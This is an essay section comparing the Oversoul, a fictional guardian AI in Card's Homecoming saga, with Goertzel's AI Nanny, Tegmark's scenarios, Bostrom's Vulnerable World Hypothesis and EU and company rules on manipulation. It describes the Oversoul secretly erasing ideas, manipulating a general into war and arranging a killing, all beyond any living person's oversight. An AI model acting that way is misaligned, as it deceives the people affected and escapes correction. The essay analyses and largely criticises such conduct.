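That is far better than one in 500 million, although the first century is a thousand times more dangerous. The case for a permanent guardian therefore depends less on how violent the settlers were than on whether their descendants could learn to manage dangerous inventions. After what had happened on Earth, the founders could reasonably doubt it, and could reasonably refuse to bet their children's lives on an 81 per cent chance. But the machine they built kept everyone from practising with such inventions, so no later generation could show that the doubt was no longer justified.

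### The guardians of Worthing

The guardians in Card's *The Worthing Saga* go much further than the Oversoul. Until they withdraw, they take away pain and memories of death and prevent people from harming themselves or others.

Smith gives two reasons for this. In one part of his article the guardians decide that they are compromising free will, and in another they decide that so much supervision takes all the meaning out of life. He connects the second reason with the Latter-day Saint principle of "opposition in all things", which holds that people need the bad in life to appreciate the good. The story also fits a reading of the war in heaven put forward by the Interpreter Foundation, in which Satan wanted to spare humankind the trial of mortal life altogether.

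The two reasons have different consequences for the Oversoul. If the problem with guardians is that they empty life of meaning, the Oversoul can stay, because people on Harmony still feel pain and remember their dead. A merchant who sends all his camels to a starving town and learns that it wasn't enough faces plenty of opposition. But if the problem is that guardians compromise free will, the Oversoul is open to the same objection even though life on Harmony has meaning, since it also makes people forget things for their protection.

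Not everyone agrees that the guardians were right to go. In an online review quoted by Collings, Gareth Rees calls the attitude to suffering in *The Worthing Chronicle*, an earlier version of the story, "disturbing and reeking of hypocrisy." Rees grants that many Christians believe pain is necessary for growth, and that they may have to believe it to reconcile a loving, all-powerful God with the state of the world, but he thinks Card fails to justify the belief. The objection is weaker against Homecoming because the Oversoul never had the power to abolish pain, only to keep wars small.

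In Smith's summary, the guardians also decide on their own to leave. He doesn't mention anyone asking the people who are about to feel pain for the first time. By Pettit's standard, the guardians have used the same unchecked power twice, once to protect people and once to stop protecting them. A mother whose child died the week after they left could object to their decision as fairly as the merchant could object to losing his wagon, if he remembered it.

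## The Oversoul beside proposals for a real guardian AI

The guardians of Worthing choose when to leave, and the Oversoul never plans to leave, but one proposal for a real guardian sets a deadline. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a machine that would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years and then give up control. People would use that time to work out how to safely bring about the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than us transform the world. His 2012 academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

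Card's novels predate all the proposals discussed here, but there is no evidence that they influenced any of them. A reader commenting on Goertzel's article thought instead of the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes over the world.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel calls his list of features a rough sketch of a class of machines, not a design.

| | The AI Nanny | The Oversoul |
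|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | as far above us as we are above apes | outwits generals but can't find its own starships |
| Surveillance | worldwide, online and in the physical world | worldwide, including people's thoughts |
| Physical power | robots, factories, vehicles and buildings | almost none |
| Its own goals | strongly inhibited from changing them | keeps its one command for forty million years |
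| Welfare | helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | leaves all three alone |
| Technology | prevents whatever would stop it doing its job | blocks far-reaching weapons and fast transport |
| Public opinion | avoids what a strong majority would oppose if they knew | no such rule |
| Correction | listens to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | hardly anyone knows that it has goals |
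| End of its rule | hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | no successor |

The Nanny would have to send robots or shut down the building to stop a forbidden laboratory, so the people inside would know it had stopped them. The Oversoul stops people without their knowledge, and this difference affects almost everything else in the table. People can tell a machine that it has misunderstood its job only if they know what it has been doing.

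The most important difference is the deadline. The Oversoul was designed to last twenty million years, 100,000 times as long as the Nanny's 200-year term, and has now run for forty million. The founders' figure seems to have been a limit on the equipment, whereas Goertzel's is a deadline for people to be ready. He wants them to spend the two centuries doing research under the Nanny's protection, but nobody on Harmony can do the equivalent research.

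The 200-year deadline is not firm. Goertzel says he picked the number for convenience, and he suggests launching the Nanny again if the hard problems are still unsolved by then. A guardian whose term people can keep renewing might last a very long time. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might find a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

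Goertzel's list also has the Nanny hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. People would influence the choice of this successor through their research and then live under it. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then goes away. When the Keeper tells the Oversoul to let Harmony do what it will, nobody takes over, which is closer to what a nanny does.

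A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* pointed out that the better AI meant to succeed the Nanny would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take research and prototypes. The Nanny would therefore have to permit some of the work it exists to prevent. The founders of Harmony made the same kind of mistake with their starships.

The rule about public opinion would have stopped some of what the Oversoul does. Luet was sure that the other parents would hate the plan to raise their children without them, so the plan fails the rule. The block on wagons is harder to judge, because a majority might well decide to live without wagons if everyone on Harmony learned how Earth was ruined. But Goertzel's rule requires the Nanny only to predict what people would think if they knew, not to ask them, so it could keep a secret for centuries as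 long as it expected them to approve.

Predicting that correctly requires a deep understanding of what people value, so some researchers doubt that a Nanny would be easier to build than Friendly AI, a vastly superhuman machine that reliably keeps goals good for people. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the same problems. Goertzel's main answer is that the Nanny wouldn't keep redesigning itself, so its builders wouldn't have to make its goals survive endless changes. That would remove one hard problem, but it wouldn't help with a goal that was badly stated to begin with, and Goertzel admits that he has no perfect solution to that. The Oversoul never changes its command to guard the people of Harmony, yet it concludes that guarding them includes breeding them and having one of them killed.

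Goertzel calls his own proposal, the Nanny, odious and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but thinks we need. His other views seem hard to reconcile with one machine that controls the world's robots. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes him as openly against regulating human-level AI, and in a 2026 talk listed under Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* he argues for decentralised systems that no company or state can capture.

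### A protector god and a gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and two of them resemble Harmony. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve.

The "protector god" is an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that makes people as happy as it can. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. The Oversoul also intervenes covertly. A trader it has made forget about wagons still feels that he runs his own business, and he does, except for the decision he never got to make. But the Oversoul isn't trying to make him happy, and it is far from all-powerful. People on Harmony also pray to it every day, and hardly any of them doubt that it exists. Their worship hides it better than disbelief would, because they think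 they already know what is watching them and so are less likely to suspect a hidden machine and go looking for it.

The "gatekeeper" is closer in purpose to the Oversoul. Its only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and it interferes as little as it can. People under it have helpful robots and can merge with machines, but it blocks technological progress forever. The Oversoul also leaves most of life alone and permits a strange mixture of technology on Harmony, but it forbids much more than the gatekeeper does, including carts.

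The Oversoul has roughly a gatekeeper's job and a protector god's methods. The combination is awkward because the protector god at least uses its secrecy to give people happier lives. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" enforces strict rules, but everybody knows about them and most people approve, so in that one respect it treats its subjects better than the Oversoul does.

### Putting the ball back

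*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that some inventions might call for drastic prevention. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that atomic bombs need rare materials, and he imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery.

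His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the condition we live in:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
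- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people before they act, and governing the whole world effectively. The founders of Harmony chose the first, which he thinks has little promise as a general solution. In his story of the battery bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard realises what he has discovered and tries to persuade his colleagues not to publish anything that leads towards it. Explaining why would spread the secret, but few of them will listen if he doesn't. Even if he persuades them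 all, somebody else will make the discovery later, and Bostrom writes that inventions cannot be undone.

The Oversoul can make people forget an invention without giving them a reason, and it does so again each time somebody rediscovers the idea. Bostrom's argument against restricting technology therefore doesn't apply on Harmony. But he also says that stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and Harmony's forty million years without wagons must be fairly close to a complete stop.

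His reasoning also supports the founders' decision not to rely on changing human nature. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to ten billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of people willing to use it prevents disaster only if the original number would have been enough and half of it would not. Across four factors of ten, the chance of that is at most about

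$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{4} \approx 0.08.$$

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To be safe, the founders would have had to make almost everybody peaceful.

He therefore turns to policing and world government. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones in it. Software detects suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain, send a drone or order an arrest. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. It is in some ways less oppressive than the Oversoul, though it sounds worse because nobody on Harmony has to wear a device. People under Bostrom's system know about the tag, can answer the officer, and can think whatever they like until they begin to act.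 People and software also watch the officers, a check that the Oversoul lacks.

Bostrom would reserve such policing for acts that nearly everyone condemns. Hardly anyone on Harmony would condemn building a wagon, and wagons couldn't kill 15 per cent of a planet's population. The founders' best defence comes from another of his images, in which some of the balls are tied together with string, so drawing one pulls out others. Wagons lead to roads, larger empires and eventually engines. But this reasoning would justify banning almost anything, including the genetic engineering that the Oversoul permits.

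### Objections to strong prevention

Bostrom himself warns that his remedies are dangerous, since surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try a different one. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that worldwide surveillance is a bad idea as things stand, partly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Supporters can reply that surveillance also helps to catch people plotting a coup, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, but this is only reassuring if the plotters aren't the ones running the surveillance.

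Critics disagree about how much Bostrom is recommending. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author argues that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered disease, and that a state with total surveillance might not bother to stop one. A commenter replies that Bostrom only analyses surveillance, and that a disease vaccines could handle wouldn't be a black ball. The reply about vaccines is correct, but it makes Bostrom's hypothesis less useful as a guide, because nobody can tell in advance which inventions have no defence. The Oversoul has the same problem and deals with it by banning inventions early.

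In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a more political worry, that measures taken in the name of humanity would end up serving a global security elite. The Oversoul avoids this for a long time because it belongs to no city or class, and even its priests don't know what it is. But when it begins to fail, it gives the knowledge of spaceflight to one wealthy family and its companions.

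Repression may also produce the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers so badly in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade Earth. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Oversoul's block, because people don't resent a ban they can't detect, but Moozh can detect it and builds his career on defying it.

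Ćirković would rather map the possible technologies in advance, so that we know which ones are black balls. He takes an example from another novel, Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes* (2005), in which "tech locks" keep each community at a fixed level of technology. These communities can look a lot like Harmony, but Schroeder's people choose which one to live in.

The world may also be safer than Bostrom fears. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that we are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes our destruction nearly inevitable. He also imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under carbon dioxide, where nobody has ever seen a fire. The inhabitants would have to study chemistry to learn that a single spark and a little oxygen could burn everything, and the same study would bring them closer to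 making the spark. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously and has begun to doubt that open research should continue forever. Harmony's founders decided the question for everyone, based on the ruin of one planet.

### The rules on hidden influence

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

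The block is clearly subliminal. The usual examples are much milder, such as the images that flash by too quickly to notice in a video, mentioned in the European Audiovisual Observatory's account of the European Commission's guidelines. The Act's preamble also mentions machine-brain interfaces, and the founders gave everyone on Harmony something like one at birth. Nafai and Issib find out about the block, but that wouldn't help the Oversoul. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban still applies when people know about a technique but can't resist it.

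The block might be legal in some cases because the article requires significant harm. A trader who forgets the idea of a wagon and goes back to loading camels has lost some money, which probably isn't enough. But harm to other people also counts, so the same block would be illegal if it kept a merchant from using wagons to save a starving town. The article has no exception for manipulation that prevents more harm than it causes, so the founders couldn't defend themselves by citing the wars the Oversoul prevented. They might have a better defence in the Act's exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

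The Oversoul's treatment of Moozh is a much clearer breach than most of its blocks. The Oversoul deliberately exploits his defiance to bring an army to Basilica, and people lose their city as a result.

Some AI companies' own rules are stricter than the law because they apply even without significant harm. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Every block the Oversoul imposes fails this test, including the harmless ones. The founders could answer, like Szilard, that disclosure would defeat the purpose. That is a real difficulty for anyone keeping a dangerous idea secret, but they can do so without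 removing the idea from other people's minds.

The case for or against the Oversoul is less one-sided under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The founders could appeal to minimising harm, and the merchant to honesty and human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, subject to human oversight. The Oversoul has been extraordinarily faithful if the founders' intent is what counts, but they have been dead for forty million years, and the people it now acts on can't give it instructions about a ban they don't know exists.
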